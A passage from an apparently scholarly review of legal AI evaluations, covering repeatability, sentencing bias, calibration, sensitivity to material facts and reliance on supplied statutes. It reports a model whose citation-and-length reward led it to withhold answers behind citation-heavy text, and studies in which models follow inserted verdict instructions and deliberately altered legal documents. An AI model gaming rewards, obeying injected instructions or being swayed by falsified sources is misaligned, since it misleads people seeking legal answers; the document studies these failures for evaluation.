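Alsagheer and colleagues report that GPT-4 had a perfect test-retest score of 1.00 for some legal prompts and an intraclass correlation of 0.42 over the full set of legal questions, which they interpret as weak consistency across related questions. The correlation is hard to interpret because different exam questions have different right answers, so a good model shouldn't answer them alike. The paper also contradicts itself, describing GPT-4 as more consistent than the other models in one place and more variable than Claude in another. The paper isn't a sound basis for ranking the six models.

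One of its puzzles shows how repeatability differs from correctness. A disease affects five people in every 1,000. A test detects every case but gives a false positive for 15 percent of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, about 149 healthy ones and five ill ones would test positive, so a person with a positive result has about a 3 percent chance of being ill. GPT-4 answered 25 percent and then 26 percent. Claude answered 10 percent and then 5.2 percent, which was much less consistent than GPT-4 but much closer to the correct figure. Lawyers face the same kind of calculation with forensic tests.

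*Same Question, Different Answers*, a December 2025 article in the *National Law Review*, has the most repeats per task. It is separate from the paraphrase study of the same name mentioned earlier. Its author ran each task 1,000 times on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, with settings chosen to maximise consistency. The table gives the range across the four models.

| Task | Simpler version | More complex version |
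|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, in multiple-choice form | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Analysis of new facts | 62–92% | 17–61% |
| Research with citations | 21–75% | below 26% |

The article counts answers as consistent only if their reasoning and outcome both match, even if their wording differs. Two memos that reach the same conclusion through different reasoning would count as inconsistent, whereas Blair-Stanek and Van Durme would count them as the same answer. Research scores may be low partly because several authorities can support the same point. At 1,000 runs per task, the 12,000 tests cover only about a dozen pairings of model and task, so the figures are precise for those few tasks but may not generalise. The steep decline in consistency from multiple-choice questions to open analysis is still plausible, because longer answers can differ in more places.

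Average scores can hide answers that change between runs or after rewording. *LAMUS* (2026), a study of models that classify passages of argument in US judgments, ran LLaMA-3-8B ten times and got accuracies between 73.72 and 75.58 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.56 points. A model that labeled each passage independently on every run, with a 75 percent chance of being right, would also have a standard deviation of about 0.56 points on a test of 6,000 passages, even though its individual answers would change often. The *LAMUS* result helps researchers compare models, but a lawyer can't use it to judge whether a particular passage would get the same label on another run.

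For models released in 2026, the best evidence is in *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), which tests how well models understand legal documents. Claude Sonnet 5 received an identical request 12 times for each of 30 items. It gave the same answer every time on 29 items, and that answer was right on 24 of them and wrong on five. That is much more stable than most of the older models were on split appeals, though the questions were presumably less contested.

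The same study then ran four versions of the request three times each. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same answer every time on only 23 items, 22 of them correctly. Its average accuracy rose slightly, from 82.5 to 85.3 percent. The number of items it got wrong every time fell from five to one, which accounts for most of the drop in consistency. With 30 items, the rise in accuracy could be due to chance, but the drop in consistency clearly didn't make the answers much worse.

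### Changed sentences, bias and accuracy

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) compare 16 models on inconsistency, bias and accuracy. They took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changed details that shouldn't affect the sentence, such as the defendant's wealth, the judge's age, or whether the court broadcast the trial online. They excluded offences for which a detail could be legally relevant, such as the defendant's occupation in bribery cases. Varying 65 kinds of detail produced 177,100 versions of the facts.

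Their inconsistency score is the share of judgments where changing one of these details changes the model's output, averaged over all the details. It is the opposite of invariance and doesn't measure stability, because the input changes. The 15 models tested at temperature 0 averaged more than 15 percent. Some of those changes may be ordinary instability, since Hu and colleagues note that identical inputs can produce different outputs even at temperature 0.

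They call a model biased if a detail shifts its sentences in one direction, for example if it nearly always adds three months for poor defendants. A model that adds three months for some poor defendants and takes off three months for others is inconsistent. They used regression to estimate the effect of each detail on the length of the prison term, and counted the statistically significant effects. They measured accuracy by comparing the models' sentences with the real ones, which differed by an average of 64.9 months.

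More inconsistent models had fewer significant biases (p = 0.013), and models with smaller sentencing errors had more of them (p = 0.004). Raising the temperature to 1 also increased inconsistency and reduced the number of significant biases. Randomness can make a bias harder to detect, so these results don't show that it makes a model fairer. Suppose two models both add two months to poor defendants' sentences. The regression will easily detect the two months in a model whose sentences otherwise barely vary, but they may not reach significance in one whose sentences vary by a year. Hu and colleagues similarly say that randomness may mask underlying biases.

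The link between accuracy and bias has at least two possible explanations. Hu and colleagues suggest that models learn the patterns of real courts, including unfair ones. Earlier research found that Chinese courts sentence people with rural household registration more harshly, and the models that reacted to this detail tended to do the same. Accuracy is measured against real sentences, so copying an unfair pattern can raise a model's score. But an average error of five years is large compared with the likely effect of such details. Another possibility is that models whose sentences are less erratic have both smaller errors and biases that are easier to detect.

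Hu and colleagues plot four relationships, but none compares inconsistency directly with accuracy. Consistency and accuracy are each associated with more detected bias. With 15 models, the reported p-values imply that the number of biases has a correlation of about −0.6 with inconsistency and −0.7 with sentencing error. Given those values, the correlation between inconsistency and error could be anything from about −0.1 to nearly 1. Inconsistent models therefore probably made larger errors, but the published correlations are also compatible with no relationship.

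### Confidence and coverage

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about tenancy law and states its confidence in each answer.

| Stated confidence | Questions | Right answers | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 90% | 0 points |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 10 points |
| 50% | 20 | 7 | 35% | 15 points |

The model gets 70 of the 100 questions right. A common measure of calibration, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of questions in each row. Here it is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 15, or 6 percentage points. If the developer relabelled the 70 percent answers as 60 percent and the 50 percent answers as 35 percent, the error would fall to zero without changing any answers, so better calibration doesn't imply more accurate legal answers.

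The confidence figures become useful when the model or its user can reject some answers. Accepting only the answers given with 90 percent confidence reduces coverage to 50 percent but raises accuracy to 90 percent. Also accepting the 70 percent answers gives 80 percent coverage and 79 percent accuracy. A firm that has a lawyer check every rejected answer might choose the stricter threshold, while one that only wants a rough first sort of its files might accept every answer.

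Repeated answers can also provide a measure of confidence. If a model gives the same answer 12 times out of 12, a user might reasonably treat that answer as certain. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* tests this measure on a larger set of items, with language models and another system called Jev.

| System | Items with 12 identical answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 84 | 67 | 79.8% |
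| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77 | 66 | 85.7% |
| Terra | 72 | 64 | 88.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76 | 70 | 92.1% |

Treating unanimous answers as certain to be correct would overestimate these systems' accuracy on them by 8 to 20 percentage points. Jev had the most unanimous answers and the lowest share of correct ones. Unanimity was still informative. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy was 84.7 percent across all 93 items, but only about 50 percent on the 17 items where its answers varied.

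Identical answers are much weaker evidence of correctness on contested questions. Claude 3.5 gave the same answer all 20 times on 447 of the 500 split appeals. Its overall agreement with the court was low enough that it can have matched the court on at most 59 percent of those 447, even if nearly all its answers on the other 53 were wrong. A user who treated its unanimous answers as certain would have been overconfident by at least 41 percentage points, measured against the court's decisions.

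### Scoring the answers a model withholds

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a model in a way that made it stop answering. They trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, with reinforcement learning, which makes higher-scoring outputs more likely. The score depended only on the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length of the response, not on whether the response gave a correct answer or any answer at all.

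They tested the model on 320 yes-or-no questions from 16 LegalBench tasks and told it to end each response with a line giving the answer. It gave a usable answer to 90.0 percent of the questions before training and 10.9 percent afterwards. Accuracy over all the questions fell from 50.0 to 7.2 percent, but accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 55.6 to 65.7 percent.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
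|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 160 | 128 | 32 |
| After training | 23 | 12 | 285 |

Whether the training helped depends on how the 285 missing answers are counted. Accuracy fell sharply if they count as errors, but rose by ten points if they are left out. Sahoo and Shenk also tracked a score that gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. The average score fell from 0.100 to 0.034, so by this measure the training did harm, but much less than the fall in overall accuracy suggests.

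In practice, a wrong legal answer often does more harm than a right one does good. If each right answer earns 1 point and each wrong one loses *k* points, the original model scores 160 − 128*k* and the trained one scores 23 − 12*k*. The trained model scores higher once *k* exceeds about 1.18, which means a wrong answer only has to do slightly more harm than a right one does good. If *k* is above 1.92, both scores are negative and the user would do better without either model. A benchmark's scoring implies a value of *k* even when the benchmark doesn't state one. For example, counting missing answers as errors sets *k* to zero, because a wrong answer then gets the same score as no answer.

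The rise in accuracy on answered questions is weak evidence of improvement. It is based on about 35 answers, for which Sahoo and Shenk give an interval of 49 to 79 percent, and the same measure fell from 54.2 to 20.0 percent on a separate set of 84 questions. The mix of questions also changed, with 18 of the 35 answers coming from just two tasks, one on consumer contracts and one on whether a sentence overrules an earlier case. If the trained model had kept its old accuracy on each task, the new mix would still have raised its score from 55.6 to about 58.5 percent. The rest of the apparent gain amounts to two or three answers.

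It is also unclear whether the model learned to withhold answers. The scoring rewarded length up to about 308 words, but the model had to stop after 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and its average response grew from 107 words to 193. Since the instructions put the answer on the last line, many responses may have reached the limit before giving it. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't yet distinguish this from a learned preference for not answering, and that a test with a higher limit would show which explanation is right.

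Either way, low confidence did not determine which answers were missing, as it must for abstention to be useful. A lawyer who reads "I don't know" can look the point up. The trained model instead produced longer responses with about ten times as many citations as before, which a reader in a hurry could easily mistake for advice.

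## Sensitivity to changes that matter in law

A model can keep its answer steady by ignoring the case in front of it. This is the main reason to expect robustness to conflict with correctness, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A model can become more invariant by responding less to the details of a case.
2. The correct legal answer can depend on a single detail.
3. A model that becomes invariant in this way will therefore get some cases wrong that it used to get right.

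The conclusion follows only if a model that learns to ignore harmless details also learns to ignore some that matter. Testing this properly would require measuring how the same model responds to both kinds of edit before and after training.

### How much can depend on one detail

Under Article 347 of China's Criminal Law, as Chen and colleagues encode it, selling less than 10 grams of methamphetamine without aggravating circumstances carries at most three years in prison, while selling 10 to 50 grams carries at least seven. In one of their example cases, a man sold 2 grams for 1,000 yuan at about five in the afternoon. Changing 2 grams to 12 adds one character to the file and moves him from the lower range to the higher one. The range stays the same if the amount is changed to 5 grams, or if the price or time of day is changed.

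A model therefore has to learn that quantities matter only when they cross a threshold. In Chen and colleagues' breakdown of 296 edited cases, the correct statutes change in 9 of the 18 cases with an edited amount, 12 of the 13 with an edited consequence, and 7 of the 24 with an edited state of mind or role. These shares are only a rough guide, because one case can combine several edits.

*Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (2021) provides some evidence from outside law that tasks differ in how much small changes should matter. It estimates how readily a text's label changes when parts of the text are replaced. Labels for whether one sentence follows from another were more sensitive than labels for whether a text is positive or negative. This difference remained when people supplied the labels, which suggests that it reflects the tasks rather than brittle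 models. Applying a statute is closer to working out what follows from a sentence than to judging its tone, so a good legal model should probably change its answers fairly often when the facts change.

### A test with both kinds of change

Suppose a test has 200 short cases, and the correct answer to every one is "theft". In 100 of them, an edit leaves that answer unchanged, for example by replacing "bicycle" with "pedal cycle". In the other 100, an edit changes the correct answer to "not theft", for example by adding that the defendant honestly thought the bicycle was his. Every model in the table gets all 200 original cases right.

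| Model | Invariance | Material sensitivity | Edited cases right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "theft" | 100% | 0% | 100 of 200 |
| Ordinary model before robustness training | 80% | 70% | 150 of 200 |
| Same model after robustness training | 95% | 50% | 145 of 200 |
| Model that works from the elements of theft | 95% | 90% | 185 of 200 |

If every defendant in the original cases is guilty of theft, a model that always answers "theft" has perfect clean accuracy and perfect invariance, so a test with only label-preserving edits would rank it first. Including some innocent defendants would expose this model, but it wouldn't catch one that uses the main facts and ignores small changes that should alter its answer.

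Robustness training cost the ordinary model five correct answers overall, but that result depends on the equal numbers of each kind of edit. If a share *q* of the edits are label-changing, the accuracy on edited cases is:

- before training = 80(1 − *q*) + 70*q* = 80 − 10*q* percent
- after training = 95(1 − *q*) + 50*q* = 95 − 45*q* percent

The two are equal when *q* is about 43 percent. Most differences between two descriptions of a case are probably harmless, so on a realistic mix the trained model would get more answers right overall but miss more of the facts that matter. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A mistaken theft verdict against an honest owner may well be worse than several inconsistent answers about pedal cycles, so the two scores should stay separate.

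Some researchers use invariance alone as evidence of sensitivity. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to identify the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, then added distractions such as irrelevant details and unrelated chat histories. The number of features the models identified changed, but the content of those features stayed much the same. Kilov and colleagues infer sensitivity from this stability because they take earlier comparisons with people to show that models already pick out the right features in cases without distractions.

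The inference is reasonable when the model has to list the features, but it is weaker for legal verdicts, because a model can reach the right verdict on a clean case without using the fact that justifies it. The model that always answers "theft" gets 200 verdicts right this way. Only an edit that changes the correct verdict shows whether the model's answer depended on the right fact.

### The families and scores in the legal test

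Chen and colleagues sort the edits in their test by the part of the legal reasoning that each one targets.

| Family | Target | Example | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judicial fairness | Factors outside the law | The defendant's wealth | No |
| Benign robustness | Wording of the facts | The same events in another order | No |
| Major premise | The governing rule | A fabricated authority | No |
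| Minor premise | Finding the relevant facts | A confusing detail that decides nothing | No |
| Conclusion | The verdict itself | An instruction to convict | No |
| Statutory elements | Facts that define the offence | The amount stolen | Yes |
| Mental state | Intent and knowledge | Negligence in place of intent | Yes |
| Exceptions and conditions | Facts that excuse, or alter the sentence | The suspect's surrender | Yes |
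| Confusing statutes | Boundaries between similar offences | Theft or fraud | Yes |

In the family of confusing statutes, the model chooses the applicable articles from a group of similar ones, or none if the whole group is irrelevant. In the other families, it compares two versions of a case.

Each of the 8,000 records for the factual edits contains an original case, an edited case and the correct statutes for both. In one record, the edits add an intermediary, a benefit and the suspect's surrender to a bribery case. Article 67 allows a lighter sentence for a suspect who surrenders, so the correct answer for the edited case also includes that article.

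The main text defines change alignment as the share of label-changing pairs for which the model's answer changes, whether or not the new answer is correct. But the appendix defines it as the average score on label-changing edits, judged against the correct statutes for the edited case. Chen and colleagues also report a stricter measure, statute correctness, which gives credit only when the model names exactly the new set of statutes.

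Scoring the new answer by how well it matches the correct one avoids rewarding wrong changes, but it can reward a model whose answer doesn't change at all. Chen and colleagues give no formula for partial matches. Their overall score averages over specific provisions, which define offences, and general provisions, such as the one on surrender. If change alignment is averaged the same way, a model that names only the bribery article both before and after the edit gets half the credit, because it is right about the offence and wrong about the surrender. The formula in the main text would give it zero. Readers need to know both whether the answer changed and whether the new answer was exactly right.

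The paper also uses "invariance" in two senses. For the factual edits, the appendix defines it as the average score on label-preserving cases, which measures correctness. For hostile instructions and other attacks, it is the share of answers that stay the same, right or wrong. Chen and colleagues attach the attacks to real judgments but make the factual edits to constructed cases averaging 135 Chinese characters, so the results don't show whether a model that resists an attack on one case would also respond correctly to a changed fact in that case. Chen and colleagues do compare several methods on both tests, including LexGuard, their own system for checking facts against formalised statutes, and that comparison bears more directly on whether robustness reduces accuracy.

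### Models that give the same judgment to every case

In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) found models that behave much like the one that always answers "theft". They studied "ordinary meaning", the meaning an ordinary speaker would give the words of a law or contract. US judges often rely on it. Judge Kevin Newsom had asked language models what "landscaping" ordinarily means, in a case about whether a contractor's insurance covered installing a trampoline.

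Purushothama and colleagues tested GPT-4 and 14 openly available models on 138 scenarios based on real insurance contracts. Each scenario gives a policy term and a loss, and the model has to say whether the policyholder is covered. In one, an accident damages a GPS unit inside a car, and the question is whether the unit counts as an "accessory". Most of the open models had been trained only on large amounts of text and, in some cases, to follow instructions.

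They measured robustness by asking about each scenario in nine ways while keeping the facts and the policy the same. For example, they changed "yes or no" to "no or yes", asked whether the person was *not* covered, asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement, and offered two lettered options in either order. For each scenario, they counted how many of the nine phrasings produced the model's more common judgment. The count could range from five (nearly an even split) to nine (unanimous).

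The second measure was correlation with people's answers. An earlier study had collected answers from more than 1,300 US English speakers, about 30 for each scenario. Purushothama and colleagues subtracted the probability a model gave to "not covered" from the probability it gave to "covered", then fitted a straight line relating this difference to the share of people who answered "covered". The resulting R², which ranges from 0 to 1, is the proportion of the variation in people's answers that the line explains.

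When asked the plainest yes-or-no question, six of the 15 models gave the same answer for at least 127 of the 138 scenarios, including three that did so for all 138. Purushothama and colleagues compare them to stopped clocks. By contrast, the majority of people favoured cover in 84 scenarios and denied it in 54. The table shows six of the 15 models, with average agreement across phrasings calculated from the published counts. "Inst" and "it" mark models trained to follow instructions.

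| Model | Covered / not covered | Phrasings in agreement, out of 9 | Best R² with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77 / 61 | 7.4 | 0.60 |
| Llama-8B-Inst | 0 / 138 | 6.9 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-7b-it | 131 / 7 | 6.8 | 0.06 |
| Llama-70B-Inst | 59 / 79 | 6.4 | 0.52 |
| Llama-1B | 138 / 0 | 6.4 | 0.01 |
| Llama-1B-Inst | 138 / 0 | 5.1 | 0.01 |

Llama-8B-Inst and Gemma-7b-it were the most consistent of the 15 models after GPT-4, and they gave the same judgment in all or nearly all scenarios. This supports the premise that a model can be fairly consistent because it responds little to the facts. Llama-1B and Llama-70B-Inst were equally consistent across phrasings, but only Llama-70B-Inst tracked people's answers to any useful degree. However, GPT-4 ranked first both in consistency and in tracking people's answers, so the most consistent model was not the least sensitive.

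Ignoring the facts didn't always make a model consistent either. Llama-1B-Inst's answers split five to four on 129 of the 138 scenarios. A model would produce that split if it answered "yes" to every yes-or-no question and always chose the same letter. It would answer "yes" both when asked whether John is covered and when asked whether he is not covered. To keep the same conclusion, it would have to change its answer from "yes" to "no" when the question includes the word "not", so even robustness to phrasing requires some sensitivity to detail.

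A model can also give a constant answer because of bias. It may respond to a material fact and still answer wrongly because its threshold for switching answers is in the wrong place. When Llama-70B-Inst had to agree or disagree that the person was not covered, it nearly always concluded that there was no cover, but its probabilities still rose and fell weakly with people's answers (R² = 0.26). *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) notes a related gap in earlier research, which tested whether models shift in the same direction as people when a factor changes, but largely ignored whether a model's 4 on a rating scale means the same as a person's 4.

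Purushothama and colleagues found that at least one phrasing reversed the judgment in 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. About 32 percent of all answers went against the model's majority judgment for that scenario, compared with about 18 percent for GPT-4. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), which is more favourable to such models, criticises another study of prompt sensitivity for reporting how widely the answers spread rather than how often the verdict flipped. That objection doesn't apply to Purushothama and colleagues' results, because they counted flipped verdicts.

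The choice of phrasings matters more. Four of the nine phrasings produced 67 percent of the minority answers. In one of those four, the model must say whether it disagrees that the person is not covered, a question that people also find difficult. With those four removed, GPT-4 gave the same answer to every phrasing in 92 scenarios, up from 5. GPT-4 is therefore much more reliable with plain questions than the full test results suggest, though a third of its judgments still depended on the phrasing.

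GPT-4's answers correlated with people's more closely than any other model's, but it still made many errors. Its probabilities predicted the majority view in only 83 percent of scenarios, even with a cut-off chosen using the human answers. Always answering "covered" would be right in 61 percent. In one scenario, paint leaks from a cracked bathtub, and the policy covers a sudden "flow of water from an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured cover, but only 17 percent of people thought the policy covered the leak.

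More recent work finds somewhat better agreement between models and people. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compares their answers to 25 difficult questions about what is reasonable, and finds that the answers tend to align but the models' vary less. A judge who consulted only the models might not learn that ordinary people were divided. Purushothama and colleagues also describe a 2026 follow-up in which GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively robust to phrasing, but its answers still did not correlate well with people's. Evidently, robustness to phrasing can improve without solving the problem of correctness, but that does not mean it makes correctness worse.

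### Rewording the question and changing the article

*Cited but Not Consulted* tests models on reworded questions and on a potentially material change to the same questions. Each question asks whether a state violated a given article of the European Convention on Human Rights. The change keeps the facts but replaces Article 8, on private and family life, with Article 3, on torture and inhuman treatment. If prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without consent, for example, Article 8 is an obvious concern but Article 3 is not.

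The table shows the share of verdicts that changed, with 95 percent intervals for the swap.

| Model | After rewording | After swapping the article | Interval for the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.8% | 33.3% | 14.8–51.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.8% | 31.0% | 13.8–48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.3% | 58.6% | 41.4–75.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.8% | 40.7% | 22.2–59.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 16.7% | 36.7% | 20.0–56.7% |

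All five models changed their verdicts at least twice as often after the swap as after the rewording, so they responded to the article and not only to new wording. The intervals are too wide to rank the models on sensitivity to the swap because there are so few cases. Some of the effect may come from unfamiliar wording, since replacing the article with an invented one changed 10.0 to 51.7 percent of verdicts.

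Llama-3.1-8B was the least invariant under rewording and changed the most after the swap. The argument from invariance predicts a pattern like this, in which steadier models are less sensitive. But a model whose verdicts vary at random would also change more often in both conditions. Five small samples can't distinguish between these explanations, and most of the pattern comes from this one model.

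An unchanged verdict after the swap isn't necessarily an error, because a state may have violated neither article. A second run therefore used cases where the correct verdicts for the two articles differ, and sensitivity rose for three of the five models. A similar test on confidentiality agreements had a small sample of 12 such cases per model. The models changed their answers in 50.0 to 66.7 percent of these cases, although the correct answer changed in all of them.

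Even these figures may overstate sensitivity. They count any change of verdict, so a model that wrongly found no violation of Article 8 and then wrongly found a violation of Article 3 would appear sensitive. This matters because Llama-3-8B was right on only 48.1 percent of the human rights cases it answered.

Another part of the study replaced the name of a precedent in US court decisions with "Doe v. Roe" and had the models pick the holding (the point of law that the precedent decided) from five options. Their choices changed in 0.0 to 21.7 percent of cases. The surrounding text remained and may have been enough to identify the holding, in which case the correct answer stayed the same and the ideal score is zero. If the edit was legally material, however, such low figures might mean that the models ignore authority.

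The study also followed the facts with instructions telling the model which verdict to give, and all five models tested usually gave that verdict. Low material sensitivity, such as often missing a change in the governing article, therefore doesn't imply resistance to misleading text.

### Who decides what is irrelevant

Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, tested whether emotional stories influence decisions that should follow a strict rule. In one scenario, an applicant with a credit score of 672 asks to refinance a mortgage, but the rule requires at least 680, so the correct decision is to refuse. One version adds a vivid story about insecure housing and personal danger, and another adds a neutral passage of similar length on a topic such as a botanical garden. A further version raises the credit score to 700, which should change the decision to approval.

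The benchmark has nine scenarios from healthcare, finance and education, with 18 versions of each, and Chun and Elkins ran it on eight models. Their main measure is the approval rate with the emotional story minus the approval rate with the neutral passage. They report the difference as Cohen's *h*, which compares two proportions:

*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂

The value of *h* was 0.003, compared with 0.3 to 0.8 in studies of people making similar decisions. If half of the applications would normally succeed, an *h* of 0.003 is a difference of about 0.15 percentage points in the success rate, an *h* of 0.3 is about 15 points, and an *h* of 0.8 is about 36.

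A model that refused everyone would also show no effect of emotion, but the version with changed evidence would detect such a model. The models responded appropriately to those changes in 82.2 percent of cases and were largely unaffected by the stories. This is good evidence that a model can ignore irrelevant facts and still notice material ones. It doesn't show what happens when training makes a given model more robust, though, and credit scores with a stated threshold are easier to apply than most legal rules.

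Chun and Elkins had originally told the models that the stories were inadmissible, so the result might only have shown that models follow instructions. But the effect remained negligible when they removed that instruction. When they placed the story among the facts as a statement by the applicant, approvals rose by 2.3 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. In five immigration scenarios, where the rules allow some exceptions, the rise was 0.8 points, which was detectable but within the 3-point margin they had set in advance as too small to matter.

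The immigration scenarios are harder to judge because hardship can be a legal ground for an exception. Chun and Elkins made their stories factually unrelated to the criteria for each decision, and they leave open whether models should respond to a story when empathy is appropriate. Real applicants mix emotion with evidence. A story about losing a job may appeal for sympathy, but it is also evidence about whether the applicant can repay a loan.

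Suppose the man who took the bicycle says he needed it to reach his dying mother. In most legal systems, this story, like a previous conviction, does not change the charge of theft but may affect the sentence, because a judge with discretion might well treat it as mitigation. A model trained to always ignore the story would be more robust on the charge but worse at sentencing.

When a rule is strict, the legislature or the lender has already decided which facts count, and a test can use that decision. When a judge has discretion, lawyers may disagree about whether a fact matters. Kilov and colleagues had two experts check added details independently, and the experts agreed almost completely on the first 30 cases. If two lawyers disagreed about whether the story of the dying mother should affect the sentence, neither an unchanged sentence nor a shorter one would clearly be an error, so the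 case wouldn't belong in either half of the test.

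## Trust in statutes and opinions supplied with the question

Supplied documents are a second reason to expect robustness to conflict with correctness. Retrieval improves answers only if the model relies on the text it receives, but a model that does so may also rely on a statute that has been repealed or altered, or that comes from another country. Training it to resist such statutes could make it worse at using reliable sources.

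The benefit of relying on supplied text is clearest when the law has changed. *Legal-R1* (2026) tested a Chinese legal model on the exact text of 500 statutory provisions, and the model scored higher on 364 of them when it could retrieve documents. Without retrieval, it recited an old version of an article on consumer rights that lacked the current clause protecting personal information.

But retrieval can also supply the old version of a statute. Search systems usually rank documents by similarity to the question, and an amendment may change only a few words, so the old and new versions can rank almost equally high. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that such a search can't guarantee legal validity, and that legal tools with retrieval now tend to cite real but outdated or incomplete sources instead of inventing them.

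Outside law, researchers have found that some models rely too much on the documents they are given and others too little. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) uses the term "compliance regime" for cases where retrieved text overrides what a model learned in training. However, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models are least likely to accept supplied text about facts that change over time. Statutes change over time, so a model might apply the old law even when the new law is supplied with the question.

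### Right and wrong statutes

In *J&H*, Hu and colleagues test both sides of the argument by adding right and wrong statutes to the prompts. The table gives accuracy on LEVEN. "Errors repaired" is the net share of unaided errors that the right statute removed, and "right answers lost" is the performance drop ratio with the wrong statute.

| Model | No statute | Right statute | Wrong statute | Errors repaired | Right answers lost |
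|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2 | 0.777 | 0.840 | 0.728 | 28% | 6% |
| ChatGLM3 | 0.734 | 0.834 | 0.652 | 38% | 11% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.671 | 0.798 | 0.625 | 39% | 7% |
| Llama 3 | 0.679 | 0.834 | 0.471 | 48% | 31% |
| Farui | 0.849 | 0.888 | 0.824 | 26% | 3% |

Llama 3 gained the most from the right statute and lost the most to the wrong one, while Farui gained and lost the least. This fits the argument from reliance. The correlation between points gained and points lost across the five models is about 0.8, but it falls to about 0.5 without Llama 3, and with so few models it could be chance. GPT-3.5 gained twice as much as Baichuan2 and lost slightly less.

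The models also started from different scores. Farui already got 85 percent of the cases right, so it could gain at most 15 points, compared with 33 for GPT-3.5. A model with good legal knowledge needs the right statute less and has more basis for rejecting a wrong one. Farui's small gain and small loss could therefore both come from its knowledge, without any conflict between using good sources and resisting bad ones. A proper test would vary how much one model relies on sources and measure the effects of both good and bad ones.

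The table also contains some evidence against the conflict. If a model chose the charge described in the supplied statute in a random third of cases and ignored the statute in the rest, it would repair a third of its errors with the right statute and lose a third of its right answers with the wrong one. Blind reliance would therefore make the last two columns equal. But every model repaired a larger share of its errors than it lost of its right answers, and for Farui the first share was almost nine times the second.

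The models may have compared the statute with the facts and followed it only when it fitted, or they may have followed it mainly when they were uncertain, which would happen more often in the cases they were already getting wrong. Either way, they relied on the right statutes more than on the wrong ones.

Whether the statutes help overall depends on how often they are the right ones. If a share *r* of them are right, Llama 3's accuracy is:

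accuracy = 0.834*r* + 0.471(1 − *r*)

This exceeds its unaided accuracy of 0.679 only if *r* is above 57 percent. For GPT-3.5 the threshold is 27 percent, so even a fairly poor search system could help it.

### Opinions from pupils and judges

In another test, Hu and colleagues added a sentence saying that someone thought the defendant had committed a similar crime. The table shows the performance drop ratio for each kind of person said to hold this view.

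| Model | Pupil | Layperson | Law student | Lawyer | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2 | 8.49% | 8.88% | 16.99% | 21.49% | 19.31% |
| ChatGLM3 | 12.53% | 18.12% | 21.53% | 32.29% | 29.16% |
| GPT-3.5 | 18.48% | 18.18% | 23.40% | 21.31% | 28.76% |
| Llama 3 | 37.70% | 39.62% | 40.06% | 42.86% | 44.18% |
| Farui | 12.49% | 11.90% | 20.38% | 22.26% | 34.63% |

The last two columns may be swapped, because *J&H*'s list of inserted sentences puts a lawyer's opinion under "judge" and a judge's under "lawyer". Either way, both professionals' opinions hurt every model's performance more than a pupil's did.

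Farui's accuracy fell by 12.49 percent when the question came with a pupil's opinion and by 34.63 percent when it came with a judge's, but by only 2.94 percent when it came with the wrong statute. Evidently, a model that resists one kind of authority won't necessarily resist another.

Hu and colleagues think a model should ignore all these opinions and decide on the facts. That seems too strict for a judge's opinion, which is usually decent evidence of the right charge, and someone unsure of the answer would be sensible to give it some weight. Every opinion in the test was wrong, so the results can't show whether deferring to judges would help in practice.

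A pupil's opinion is hardly evidence, so the losses in the first column are the clearer failure. Losses were largest when the opinion appeared at the beginning or end of the prompt and smallest when it appeared in the middle, although its position has nothing to do with its authority.

### European acts with altered wording

In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues test newer models on much longer documents. Sycophancy here means agreeing with whatever a user or a document suggests. Their dataset, LEGAL-LINK-EU, has 1,127 multiple-choice questions about pairs of EU legal acts dating from 1953 to 2025. It includes 161 questions for each of seven relations: one act may repeal another, repeal it implicitly, make it obsolete, correct it, complete it, extend its validity or extend its application.

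One question is about which rules governed catches of saithe and herring on 30 December 1983. A new regulation had replaced the rules on saithe but left herring under an earlier regulation. A language model produced a misleading version of the text by adding the word "uniform" to the new regulation's title, inserting a clause applying it to all fishing voyages, and moving the provisions on herring elsewhere. The altered text appears to support the wrong answer that the new regulation governed both fish.

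The study has four parts, which Molfetta and colleagues call axes:

- **Knowledge recall:** the model answers without any documents.
- **Knowledge grounding:** it receives the genuine documents.
- **Knowledge confidence:** it receives altered documents. This part doesn't measure calibration, despite its name.
- **Format perturbation:** the form of the question changes, for example by removing the correct option.

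Gemini 3 Flash produced the altered documents by rewriting the text in separate chunks. It changed dates, the scope of provisions or the relations between rules, or added details that encouraged a wrong reading. Its instructions were to mislead by implication and never state the wrong answer. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions. Three other language models checked a sample of 100 with the original documents, but Molfetta and colleagues report no check by lawyers.

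They ran the same three document conditions on MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

| Model | Law, no text | Law, genuine | Law, altered | Medicine, no text | Medicine, genuine | Medicine, altered |
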